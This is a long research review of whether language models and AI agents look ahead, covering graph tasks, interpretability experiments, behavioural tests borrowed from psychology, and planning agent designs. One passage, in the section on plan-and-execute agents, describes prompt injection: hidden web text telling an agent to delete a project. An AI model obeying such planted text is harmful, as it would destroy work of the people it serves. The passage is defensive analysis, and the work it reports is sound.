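Developers normally train language models by *teacher forcing*. At each position, the model is given the correct answer so far and predicts the next token. When it has to predict the 3, it already has the 6, so it can find the arrow that starts at 6 and copy the other end without needing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

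Once the model can copy all the later nodes, it has nothing more to learn from them. Only predicting the first node can still train it to work backwards, which takes several operations in a row. If the network could use any of ten operations at each of four stages, there would be 10,000 combinations, and nothing in training would indicate that a combination was nearly correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the task this way grows exponentially with the number of stages. Learning could be much easier if the network tended to repeat the same operation at every stage, since there would then be only ten options to try.

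They trained three models on 200,000 graphs for each layout. The largest, GPT-2 Large, gave these percentages of correct paths when each path had five nodes, including the centre:

| Number of arms | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Predicting the whole path from the graph | Writing the path backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
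| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than guessing, even on new graphs with the same layout as the training graphs. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed its arm to the end, wherever it led, except on graphs with 20 arms. When given the correct first node, a small model was highly accurate even on long paths, so compounding errors didn't cause the original failure.

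The multi-token remedy hid the earlier nodes of the answer from the model, so it had to predict every node from the graph alone. Accuracy improved first for the nodes nearest the goal and later for those nearer the start, which suggests that the network learned to work backwards. If it did, it would have had to compute the whole path before it could output the first node correctly. But the remedy was unreliable. GPT-2 Large failed on the graph with 20 arms and on the one with two arms of 20 nodes. Of the two smaller models, one solved only the smallest graph and the other solved none.

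When the model writes the path backwards, from the goal to the start, every step is a simple lookup. It succeeds at this, which shows that it can perform the individual operations.

### What made the task hard

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) confirmed the failure and then simplified the task to find the cause. Asking for only the first node didn't help, as Bachmann and Nagarajan also found, so copying doesn't directly interfere with learning that node. Copying instead leaves the model with a problem that is too hard on its own.

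The order of the input also mattered. When Frydenlund kept each arm's arrows together and put the question before the graph, a GPT-style model solved the task in all 11 training runs with two, three, four and five arms. It never solved the task when the arrows were shuffled. Each position in such a model can use information only from earlier positions, which makes it harder to connect arrows that appear in the wrong order.

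A model that could read the input in both directions did better. Frydenlund gave it extra layers and trained it on batches that paired the same graph with different goals, so it would learn to attend to the goal. It then solved the shuffled task in at least 91% of runs for each number of arms.

Frydenlund also proved that a GPT-style network can represent a solution, although training might not find it. The simplest algorithms follow the arms one arrow at a time, so the number of layers they need grows in proportion to the arm's length. With a more complicated algorithm, the number grows only with the logarithm of that length. Either way, the network's depth limits how far it can look ahead before producing a token.

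Frydenlund's second reply, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), blamed an excess of supervision and reported ways to train GPT-style models to solve the task. Other researchers changed what the model has to predict:

- Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, hid a random share of the tokens and had the model fill them in, so that it practised using later tokens to predict earlier ones. Accuracy with two arms was 100%, compared with 50% for ordinary training. Adding reversed copies of the training sequences gave only 49%.
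- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained a model to predict the order in which tokens would appear as well as the next token. It was the only method tested there that solved graphs with five arms of length five perfectly. Versions that predicted four future tokens separately failed.
- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had the model predict its own next internal state and reported close to 100% success on every layout tested.
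- *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) used models that can fill in an answer in any order. Some became almost perfect with five arms, but other runs made no progress, apparently because they had not found the backward route.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) again found that next-token training failed and multi-token training succeeded. Together, these results suggest that the main obstacle is the training objective rather than writing one token at a time. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) similarly attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

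It's less clear how much this matters for current agents. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund expects the failure in tasks where a model must reconstruct a graph from shuffled arrows, but doubts that it applies generally. The task also prevents the model from writing out its working before it answers, while an agent can usually write several sentences before it acts. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) keeps this restriction to test planning inside the network.

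### Why finding a future step isn't enough

Researchers often look for internal lookahead with a *probe*, a small program they train to predict something from a network's activations. Even if a probe can predict a chess program's next three moves, the program may not have planned them. Suppose a migrating agent has a list of files in its context and always opens the next one. Before the agent opens the first file, a probe could predict the third because the activations contain information about the list, even though the agent's choice of the first file doesn't depend on the third.

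*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe may also find information the network never uses, or do some of the computation itself.

To test whether a choice depends on a later step, researchers have to change the network's representation of that step and see whether the choice changes. They can suppress the representation, add a different one, or replace some activations with those from another input (*activation patching*). If the agent still opens the same first file after they suppress its representation of the third file, they have no evidence that the first choice depended on that representation.

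The new output also has to make sense. A large enough disturbance will change almost anything a network does, so nonsense is weak evidence that the researchers changed its plan. The evidence is stronger if the network instead takes coherent steps that lead to a different ending.

### Chess, Sokoban and a rhyme

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied how the network chooses a move without the search. They patched the activations for individual squares and found that the first move depended unusually strongly on squares involved in later moves. They also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

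The patching results are the strongest evidence that Leela's network looks ahead, because they show that its choice depended on the later moves. But Jenner and colleagues used positions in which Leela found a single best line, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, or whether it compares several lines as a search program does.

Playing chess well doesn't by itself show that a network looks ahead internally. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on positions from 10 million chess games. Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses search, had scored the legal moves in each position, giving about 15 billion examples. The trained network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without an explicit search. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

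This is amortised planning. Stockfish did the searching in advance, and the network learned to approximate the results, including for positions it had never seen. The network may trace later moves internally, as Leela's does, or it may recognise patterns that go with good moves, and we can't tell which from its rating. When several moves led to a nearly certain win, it could switch between winning plans without finishing the game, and better scores for individual moves wouldn't necessarily fix this. The researchers used Stockfish to choose the move in those cases.

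In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner. They used probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, how the agent would later move onto it and which way it would push any box there. Together, these predictions mapped the agent's future route, which the network refined over several rounds of computation. When the researchers altered the corresponding activations, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, and it began to benefit from this extra time at about the same point in training as the internal plans emerged.

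In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied lookahead in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in an experiment described in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025). They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, its representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Claude normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that Claude had been choosing them to lead up to it.

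Bachmann and Nagarajan speculated that models trained by teacher forcing on stories would invent conflicts without first planning how to resolve them. The rhyme shows that a language model can plan the end of a line before writing its beginning, though a line of verse requires much less planning than a plot.

### How far ahead do language models look?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes, then measured how much information the codes from before the answer contained about the model's state at each later token. In the grammar task, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens. In the path task, it stayed high, and on short paths the activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about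 the first. This would make sense if the models worked backwards from the goal.

Each graph also had two correct paths and a decoy. On short paths, the activations of the model with ordinary training contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it didn't choose as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. Training on several future tokens didn't consistently change the overall pattern. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't claim to measure planning directly, and they didn't intervene to test whether the models used this information.

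In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to list 60 random adult heights. They used regression to predict later heights from the models' activations, and the predictions were much less accurate for heights further ahead. But predictions of the height eight tokens ahead, the third height to come, improved as the list grew. The share of variation explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. Yan and colleagues suggest that a human prompt is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so its early plans shift until its own text makes up most of the context.

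The later numbers may have been easy to predict even if the models did not plan them, because the models always chose the most probable token and their lists could have settled into regular patterns. Each regression also used thousands of activation values from only 69 lists, which makes a close fit easier to get. Because the experiment did not alter any activations, it can't show whether information about later numbers affected the models' choice of earlier ones.

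Nainani and colleagues looked for internal features that represented a later token, then suppressed them before the model had written that token. They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token between the next token and the later one, and removed the later token from the answer. They excluded cases where the output became nonsense or the later token was already in the prompt.

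By this test, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, did not plan its rhyme. It completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The test might miss some plans, because changing the planned ending might not change the next token if two possible lines begin with the same word.

Gemma sometimes looked ahead when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma could solve and found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and no clear evidence of either in the rest. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second value. It wrote a comma and then the sorting rule, which included a "1" eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers suppressed the features for that "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

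They also tested the base version of Gemma, before the instruction tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it represented both the correct continuation of a formula and a wrong one. When they suppressed the wrong one, the model wrote the correct formula. This is unusually good evidence that the wrong representation caused the error, because random damage to a network seldom corrects its answer. The result also suggests that next-token training can produce some lookahead, and that later training helps a model choose between the plans it forms.

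A single command may be longer than eight tokens, and the code migration takes several hundred commands. None of these experiments on language models tested whether activations can represent steps that far ahead, though an agent can also keep such steps in its context.

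## How can behaviour show whether an agent looks ahead?

An agent can succeed at a long task by looking ahead or by relying on good habits, so success alone doesn't show which it did. Activation studies can sometimes distinguish the two, but outsiders can't inspect the networks of most leading commercial models. Behavioural tests need only the agent's choices. They put the agent in a situation where looking ahead would lead to one action and a good habit would lead to another.

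### Changing the reward or the route

Psychologists first designed such tests for rats. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze without food. When he later added food, their performance improved abruptly, so they had already learned much of the layout. Edward Tolman called this *latent learning*. In a version that Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, rats first found food in the maze on the eleventh day. By the next day, they made about as few errors as rats that had been fed there from the start. An animal that learned only by repeating rewarded turns would have improved gradually.

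Tolman and Honzik also blocked rats' routes to food. Their maze had a short, a medium and a long path to the food, and the short and medium paths shared a final stretch. When the short path was blocked near its beginning, the rats took the medium one. When the shared stretch was blocked, most of them turned back and took the long path. A rat with a fixed order of preference among the paths would have tried the medium path in both cases.

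*Outcome revaluation* changes the value of an outcome instead. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters later make it ill after it eats the same food somewhere else. They then return it to the lever without delivering food, so that it can't learn from the consequences of pressing. The rat presses less from the start if it considers what pressing would produce, but continues as before if pressing is a habit. Rats usually press less after moderate training but keep pressing after very long training.

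Blocking a route is a stricter test of lookahead than changing the rewards, because an agent can pass the reward version without looking ahead when it chooses. It may have stored a *successor representation*, which records how often it expects to visit each state later, given the state it is in now. Multiplying these expected visits by the new rewards gives correct values immediately. But blocking a route makes the stored expectations wrong, and the agent has to correct them through experience.

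### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a test that can be repeated hundreds of times with the same person. In each round, the participant chooses between two symbols, called left and right here. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. The participant then chooses between two options on that screen, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the participant always has something to learn.

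The researchers compared two strategies. A *model-free* agent repeats choices that have led to reward, without representing how the choices lead there. A *model-based* agent uses the 70% and 30% probabilities to work out what each first choice is worth:

value of left = 0.7 × V(pink) + 0.3 × V(blue)

Here V is the value of the better option on that screen.

Suppose the better option on each screen has an estimated value of 0.5 and the other has 0.3, so left and right are both worth 0.5. The agent chooses left, then picks the better option on the screen it reaches. It moves its estimate for that option 40% of the way towards the result, 1 for a reward and 0 for none. The model-free agent changes its estimate for left by the same amount, while the model-based agent recalculates left and right with the formula. The values for the next round are:

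| Screen after choosing left | Reward | Model-free: left, right | Model-based: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink (common) | Yes | 0.70, 0.50: repeat left | 0.64, 0.56: repeat left |
| Blue (rare) | Yes | 0.70, 0.50: repeat left | 0.56, 0.64: switch to right |
| Pink (common) | No | 0.30, 0.50: switch to right | 0.36, 0.44: switch to right |
| Blue (rare) | No | 0.30, 0.50: switch to right | 0.44, 0.36: repeat left |

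The agents differ only after a rare transition. When left happens to lead to blue and blue gives a reward, the model-based agent switches to right, because right leads to blue more often.

Neither agent is myopic. The first choice never brings a reward itself, so an agent that scored it by immediate reward would be indifferent between left and right. The model-free agent has learned that its first choice affects a later reward, but it doesn't work out how.

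Daw and colleagues tested 17 people over 201 rounds each and found both patterns. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size and direction of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight on the model-based values was 39%.

Winnings in this task would not have shown whether people were looking ahead. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated agents with different mixtures of the strategies, and the model-based ones earned no more than the others. The researchers then designed a version of the task in which looking ahead does increase winnings, and people relied on it more.

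The test can still mislead. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* shows that changes to the task's structure alter the behaviour expected from each strategy. A more elaborate habit can also imitate lookahead. If the payments are stable for long enough, an agent may learn that choosing right tends to pay after a win on blue, and follow that rule without calculating anything. A language model might also have learned the rule from published descriptions of the experiment.

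### When the attractive move loses later

A single move in a game can test whether an agent looks ahead. In the version of four-in-a-row that researchers use, two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Suppose the opponent has two adjacent pieces in a row, with two empty squares on each side. The agent can block them or take a square near the centre that extends its own line to two. If it extends its own line, the opponent adds a third piece and threatens to win at both ends. The agent can block only one end, so it loses on the opponent's next move.

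A *ply* is a single move by one side. Counting the agent's own move as the first ply, this loss comes on the fourth. In a matched control, one of the agent's pieces sits beside the pair, so the opponent can threaten only one end and the centre move is safe. An agent that simply prefers the centre will play there in both positions, while one that looks four plies ahead will block in the first position and may take the centre in the control. Wang and colleagues used a similar idea in their knowledge-graph traps.

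But an agent may block because it has learned that open pairs are dangerous. It would then pass this test by looking only at the next board, so we also need evidence about how it reached the decision.

### Do language models act on the lookahead they write?

Models trained to reason at length often write out possible futures before answering. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used four-in-a-row to test whether those futures affect the choice. They ran a tournament of 27 models, with four games per pair, or 1,404 in total. They could read the full reasoning of 14 models, which gave them 9,696 traces.

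GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered. A person also drew trees for 140 traces. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and matched completely in 75%.

The models' trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78, so a typical trace would not reach the loss in the example above. An earlier study of people playing the same game inferred depths of 4 to 6 plies, which increased with expertise. Models with larger trees won more often, but only because they considered more first moves. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of first moves, depth did not predict win rate. However, there were only 14 models, and breadth and depth rose together, so this regression can't exclude a modest benefit from depth.

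They then tried to predict each move from the tree. Their formula scores a board roughly as follows:

score = w₀ × centre lead + Σ wᵢ × (own patternsᵢ − C × opponent's patternsᵢ)

The patterns are lines of two, three or four pieces that could still become a winning line. The weights w and the factor C come from fitting the formula to each language model's choices. The formula above applies when the opponent is about to move. When the model is about to move, C multiplies the model's patterns instead.

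The researchers compared four ways of using this score:

- **No tree.** Score every legal move by the board it produces, ignoring the trace.
- **Myopic.** Do the same, but only for the first moves that appear in the trace.
- **Full tree.** Score the boards at the ends of the branches and work backwards, assuming that each side makes its best move.
- **Discounted tree.** Mix the score of each board with the scores further along the branch, with a weight γ on the later ones.

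The myopic version predicted moves better than the full tree for all 13 models with enough data. When the two versions disagreed and one was right, the myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier study of human players, tree search predicted choices better than the myopic version.

Chen and colleagues use "myopic" in a different sense from the one in earlier sections. A line of three matters only because it may become a line of four, so a score that rewards it already contains some foresight. Their result is evidence that the models choose without lookahead, but it doesn't show that the models ignore the future. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats (a higher C) also won more often. A player can avoid the open-pair trap by giving weight to those threats, without working through the next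 four plies.

The comparison may also be somewhat biased against the full tree. If a trace includes the opponent's replies to only some moves, the full tree compares boards after a damaging reply with boards where the opponent has not yet replied. It may therefore undervalue the moves that the language model examined most carefully. The factor C adjusts for whose turn it is, but perhaps not by enough. With a more general set of patterns, the myopic version again fitted better than the full tree for every model, but γ was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them, so later boards may have had some influence on those three.

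### Removing the lookahead

Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning traces of three models. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph by its role and the moves it simulated. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave each model the rest of its reasoning, and made it choose again almost immediately, so that it could not repeat the analysis.

| Edit to the trace | Moves that changed in the three models |
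|---|---|
| Delete the final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also delete everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Instead, also delete the longest analysis of another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Delete everything about the chosen move, then restore paragraphs that simulate only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Also restore paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

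Deleting the text about the chosen move changed many decisions, so the reasoning did affect the choice. But restoring the shallow paragraphs brought back nearly all the original choices, and adding the opponent's replies made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it.

The experiment leaves another explanation open. A model might work through four plies and then write, "So this move is strong." That verdict mentions only the first move, so it could be among the restored paragraphs. The model could then use the verdict to choose correctly, even though it had needed the deleted lookahead to reach that verdict. A stronger experiment would also delete such verdicts, or change a predicted reply early in the trace and let the model continue reasoning from there.

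Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might ignore its deeper analysis. It may be unable to combine results scattered over a long text, or it may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring the analysis may also be reasonable, because if a model often gets the board position wrong after three imagined moves, the position after one move is a more reliable basis for its choice.

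The study covers only one game. Chen and colleagues also note that they read the models' depth from written reasoning, whereas the human figures came from fitting a model to people's moves. Language models might also look ahead inside the network without writing it down. The analysis excludes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which played in the tournament, because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. All the models it covers date from 2025 or earlier, and the much stronger models of 2026 may not choose in the same way.

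### Maps, routes and rewards in language models

Ida Momennejad and colleagues applied Tolman's methods to language models in 2023 in a set of tests called CogEval. They described small networks of rooms in words and asked eight models to find routes to rewards. In some tests, they then moved the reward, changed a connection between rooms, or added a shortcut or a detour. The models did well in a few simple layouts, but elsewhere they often invented connections or went round in loops. The paper's subtitle is "No emergent planning". The models, which included GPT-4 and the first version of Claude, predate reasoning models, so these results are an early baseline.

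Momennejad and colleagues suggested that the models might not grasp how the rooms were connected. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* that later models can represent simple connections. They told 11 models facts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text didn't state. The larger models could usually infer that Carol was Alice's granddaughter, even when random strings of letters replaced the names.

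The researchers then replaced the internal activity for "Beth" with the activity for "Eve" from a similar story about another family. The models now treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. This suggests that they represent a position in the family separately from the name of the person in it. The models mostly stored each relationship as a separate link and combined the links when a question required it, rather than building a complete map in advance. An agent could use links like these to look ahead, but the researchers only asked the models about relationships, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would use the links to choose an action.

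In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a simplified two-step task. The model chose left or right to reach one of two states, which earned no reward, and then chose left or right again for a reward. Each of the 100 experiments had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven to help the model explore. Llama 3 70B often learned the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

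A learning rule that passes later rewards back to earlier choices predicted Llama's behaviour better than a myopic rule did (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). Llama therefore took account of rewards beyond the next state. When Demircan and colleagues switched off an internal feature that tracked the learning rule's prediction errors, Llama's performance fell. But each choice in this task always led to the same place, so there were no rare transitions and a model-free agent could do just as well. The experiment is evidence against myopic selection, but not for lookahead.

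In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a parallel to the unrewarded rats. They first trained models on the models' own answers to mathematics problems without checking whether the answers were right, then rewarded correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on six sets of problems rose from 9.4% to 22.3% after the first stage and to 41.3% after the second. The same model reached 40.6% with rewarded training alone. Across the six models they tested on mathematics, the unrewarded stage added 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points to the final average.

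The parallel with Blodgett's rats is loose. His rats explored a place and then used what they had learned to reach a reward that hadn't been there before. Xiong and colleagues' models had more training on similar problems, and nothing changed that would have turned a good choice into a bad one. Their theoretical explanation also assumes that the model already tends to shift probability towards better tokens, which is close to what it is meant to explain. The result is about how to train a model and doesn't show whether the trained model looks ahead.

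### Imitating people who look ahead

A language model can also produce the human pattern in the two-step task because its developers trained it to predict what people do. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines what Centaur's results on the two-step task can show.

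Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on human choices in this task was 0.51, compared with about 0.59 for a psychological model of the task. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 60% and 56% for the choice a person actually made. When Centaur generated its own choices, they varied between the model-free and model-based patterns much as people's choices do.

But Centaur was trained to match people's choices, however people made them. If a participant had a lucky win on blue and then switched to right, Centaur learned to predict the switch. It could do so by looking ahead as the participant did, or by learning that people with a certain history tend to switch. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term *ascription fallacy* for inferring that a system shares people's mechanisms because it behaves like them.

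To support this, they gave ordinary language models a file describing the task's rewards, without training them on human decisions. They report that these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. They caution that the comparison is only descriptive, since they had to estimate probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times. They also argue that Centaur has no mechanism for lookahead because it contains no explicit table of transition probabilities. This argument is less convincing, because a network could represent those probabilities in its activations.

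To test an agent rather than a predictor, researchers should let it choose for its own reward and then change what earns that reward. For example, they could tell it that wins on blue no longer count. An agent that looks ahead should then start choosing left, which leads to pink more reliably, while one that imitates earlier participants may keep choosing as they did.

### A test for agents that work for hours

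These experiments are all shorter than a code base migration, but researchers could use the same designs there. Suppose an agent can write a wrapper, a short piece of code that accepts calls in the new library's style and passes them to the old library. The wrapper would make sixty failing tests pass at once. But according to a project document that the agent reads at the beginning, the company will delete the old library in the last stage, several hundred actions later, and every file that relies on the wrapper will then need rewriting.

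A matched control would use the same code and a document of the same length, but the company would keep the old library. Suppose the agent writes the wrapper in 80 of 100 control runs. If it also does so in 78 of 100 runs where the company will delete the library, there is little sign that the deletion affected its choice. If the number falls to 30, the deletion probably did. Researchers could then schedule the deletion for an earlier or later stage to find out how far ahead it can be and still affect the choice. They should also ask the agent in separate runs what the deletion would do to the wrapper, because an agent that doesn't understand the consequence can't take it into account.

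The task also has to be unfamiliar. Programmers often warn against relying on a library that is about to disappear, so an agent might avoid the wrapper because it has learned that advice. Researchers could invent a library whose rules make the advice wrong. For example, the last stage might convert wrapped calls automatically but break calls that the agent had rewritten by hand. An agent that works out the consequences should then write the wrapper, and one that follows the usual advice should not.

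Finally, researchers need to intervene on the supposed lookahead. If the agent writes in its notes that the wrapper will fail in the last stage, they can change the note to say that it will still work, make the project document agree, and let the agent continue. They would also have to remove any verdict such as "avoid the wrapper", or the agent could follow that instead of the prediction. As a control, they can change an unrelated note of similar length. If only the first edit leads the agent to write the wrapper, its choice depended on the predicted consequence. If the agent writes no such notes, researchers would have to edit its activations.

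## Do agents that plan first do better than agents that decide as they go?

Developers can write the scaffold so that an agent has to produce a plan or compare possible futures before it acts, instead of relying on the language model to look ahead by itself. Agents built this way often do better than agents that decide as they go. But they usually also get more calls to the model, better notes or extra training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from planning.

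### Four designs

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, the reactive loop, in 2022. The agent generates a thought, takes an action and receives an observation, then repeats these steps until the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches its step limit.

*Plan-and-execute* agents divide the work between a planner and an executor, which may be the same model with different prompts:

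1. The planner turns the request into a list of steps.
2. The executor carries out the next step, using one or more actions.
3. In versions with replanning, the planner reads the result and rewrites the rest of the list. In other versions the list stays as it was.
4. The program returns to step 2 until no steps remain.

ADaPT, which Archiki Prasad and colleagues published in 2023, plans only after an attempt without a plan fails. An executor first tries the whole task. If it fails, a planner splits the task into smaller ones, and the program handles each of those in the same way, down to a fixed depth.

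Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), also from 2023, explores several sequences of actions before settling on one. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. At each state the model proposes several actions, the program tries them, and the model scores the results. To decide which branch to extend next, the program adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited:

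priority = average score + w × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the state where it begins, and w sets the size of the bonus. With w = 1, a branch averaging 0.6 after ten visits has a priority of 1.10, and a neighbouring branch averaging 0.5 after two visits has a priority of 1.61. LATS therefore extends the second branch. LATS then updates the averages along the whole path, so a failure at the end lowers the scores of the early actions that led to it.

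The designs differ in how many model calls they need. If each action takes one call, a 20-action task needs 20 calls in a reactive loop, 21 with a fixed plan and about 40 with replanning after every action. LATS needs several calls for each state it explores.

### One task in two designs

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. We can make the task slightly harder by asking for the top contributor of the past year.

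Suppose a reactive agent is asked to follow the person who contributed most to a project in the past year. It opens the list of contributors, which ranks people by everything they have ever done for the project. The obvious next actions are to click on the first name and press "Follow". Each action is sensible, but the agent follows the wrong person because nothing on the page draws its attention to the words "past year" in its prompt.

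A planner might write four steps: open the list, set the period to the past year, open the first profile, and press "Follow". This plan accounts for the period, but if the first entry is an automated account with no "Follow" button, an executor with a fixed plan has no instruction that applies. A reactive agent could take the next name on the list. So could an agent that replans, because its planner would see the list before writing the remaining steps. In Erdogan and colleagues' version, the planner also copies the contributor's name into the plan once the agent has found it, so the plan serves as notes too.

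A fixed plan helps protect an agent from instructions hidden in web pages, an advantage that doesn't show up in success rates. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points out that outsiders can plant such instructions, and that a reactive agent reads the pages before it chooses its next action. If a profile page contained hidden text telling the agent to delete the project, a plan written beforehand would have no step for deletion. The text could still corrupt what the agent types into a form. Replanning gives up some of this protection because the planner then reads the pages too.

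### Three explanations of a gain

An agent with a planner could do better for three reasons. It may have foresight, taking an early step because of something that comes later. The plan may also help it remember. The reactive agent on GitHub failed because it lost track of a condition, and a short list of requirements might have helped it as much as a plan. Finally, a planning agent makes more calls to the model, and extra calls can catch mistakes even when they involve no planning, as voting did in the million-step Tower of Hanoi run.

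Each explanation suggests a control. Researchers can test for memory by giving the reactive agent the planning agent's notes without the future steps. They can test for computation by giving both agents the same number of calls, and for foresight by replacing only the plan's predicted outcomes with wrong ones. Few published comparisons include any of these controls.

### Planning on websites

Erdogan and colleagues tested their planner on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a map service. Both planner and executor were copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The percentages of completed tasks were:

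| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |

An untrained planner helped an untrained executor a little but made a trained one perform much worse. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the drop to plans that didn't suit the particular websites and so confused the executor. An agent that already knows its environment can therefore do worse when it follows a plan from one that doesn't.

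The trained planner helped, but its training included about 15,000 artificial plans that the reactive agent never saw. More training alone may not explain the gain, because when the executor worked without a planner, adding 923 recorded attempts to its original 1,113 training examples raised its score by only 0.6 points. A different kind of training might have raised it more. WebRL, a similar-sized Llama model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions directly, scored 49.1%, which is better than the fixed plan but worse than replanning.

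Replanning added ten points for the trained executor, which is the result that most favours planning. But it also roughly doubled the number of calls, gave the agent updated notes after every action, and came with more training examples. Any of these three changes could explain the gain. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow, and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

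### Planning in a house with hidden objects

Choi and colleagues came closer to a controlled test when they evaluated an agent that builds a tree of subgoals. They used 100 household tasks in a simulator where the agent can't see what is in a room or a cupboard until it looks, so an agent planning in advance can't know which cupboard to open for the juice. Agents that wrote a complete plan at the start succeeded on 0% or 1% of tasks with all seven models tested. Sampling 50 plans and switching among them as observations came in raised the best result to only 9%. Plain ReAct, which decides as it goes, succeeded on between 6% and 33%.

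The tree avoids this problem because a node can add subgoals during the task. Choi and colleagues also varied two memory aids: a store of examples from earlier tasks, and a shared record of where the agent had seen each object. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the success rates were:

| Memory aids | ReAct | Tree of subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 31% |
| Record of objects | 18% | 47% |
| Earlier examples | 26% | 48% |
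| Both | 31% | 61% |

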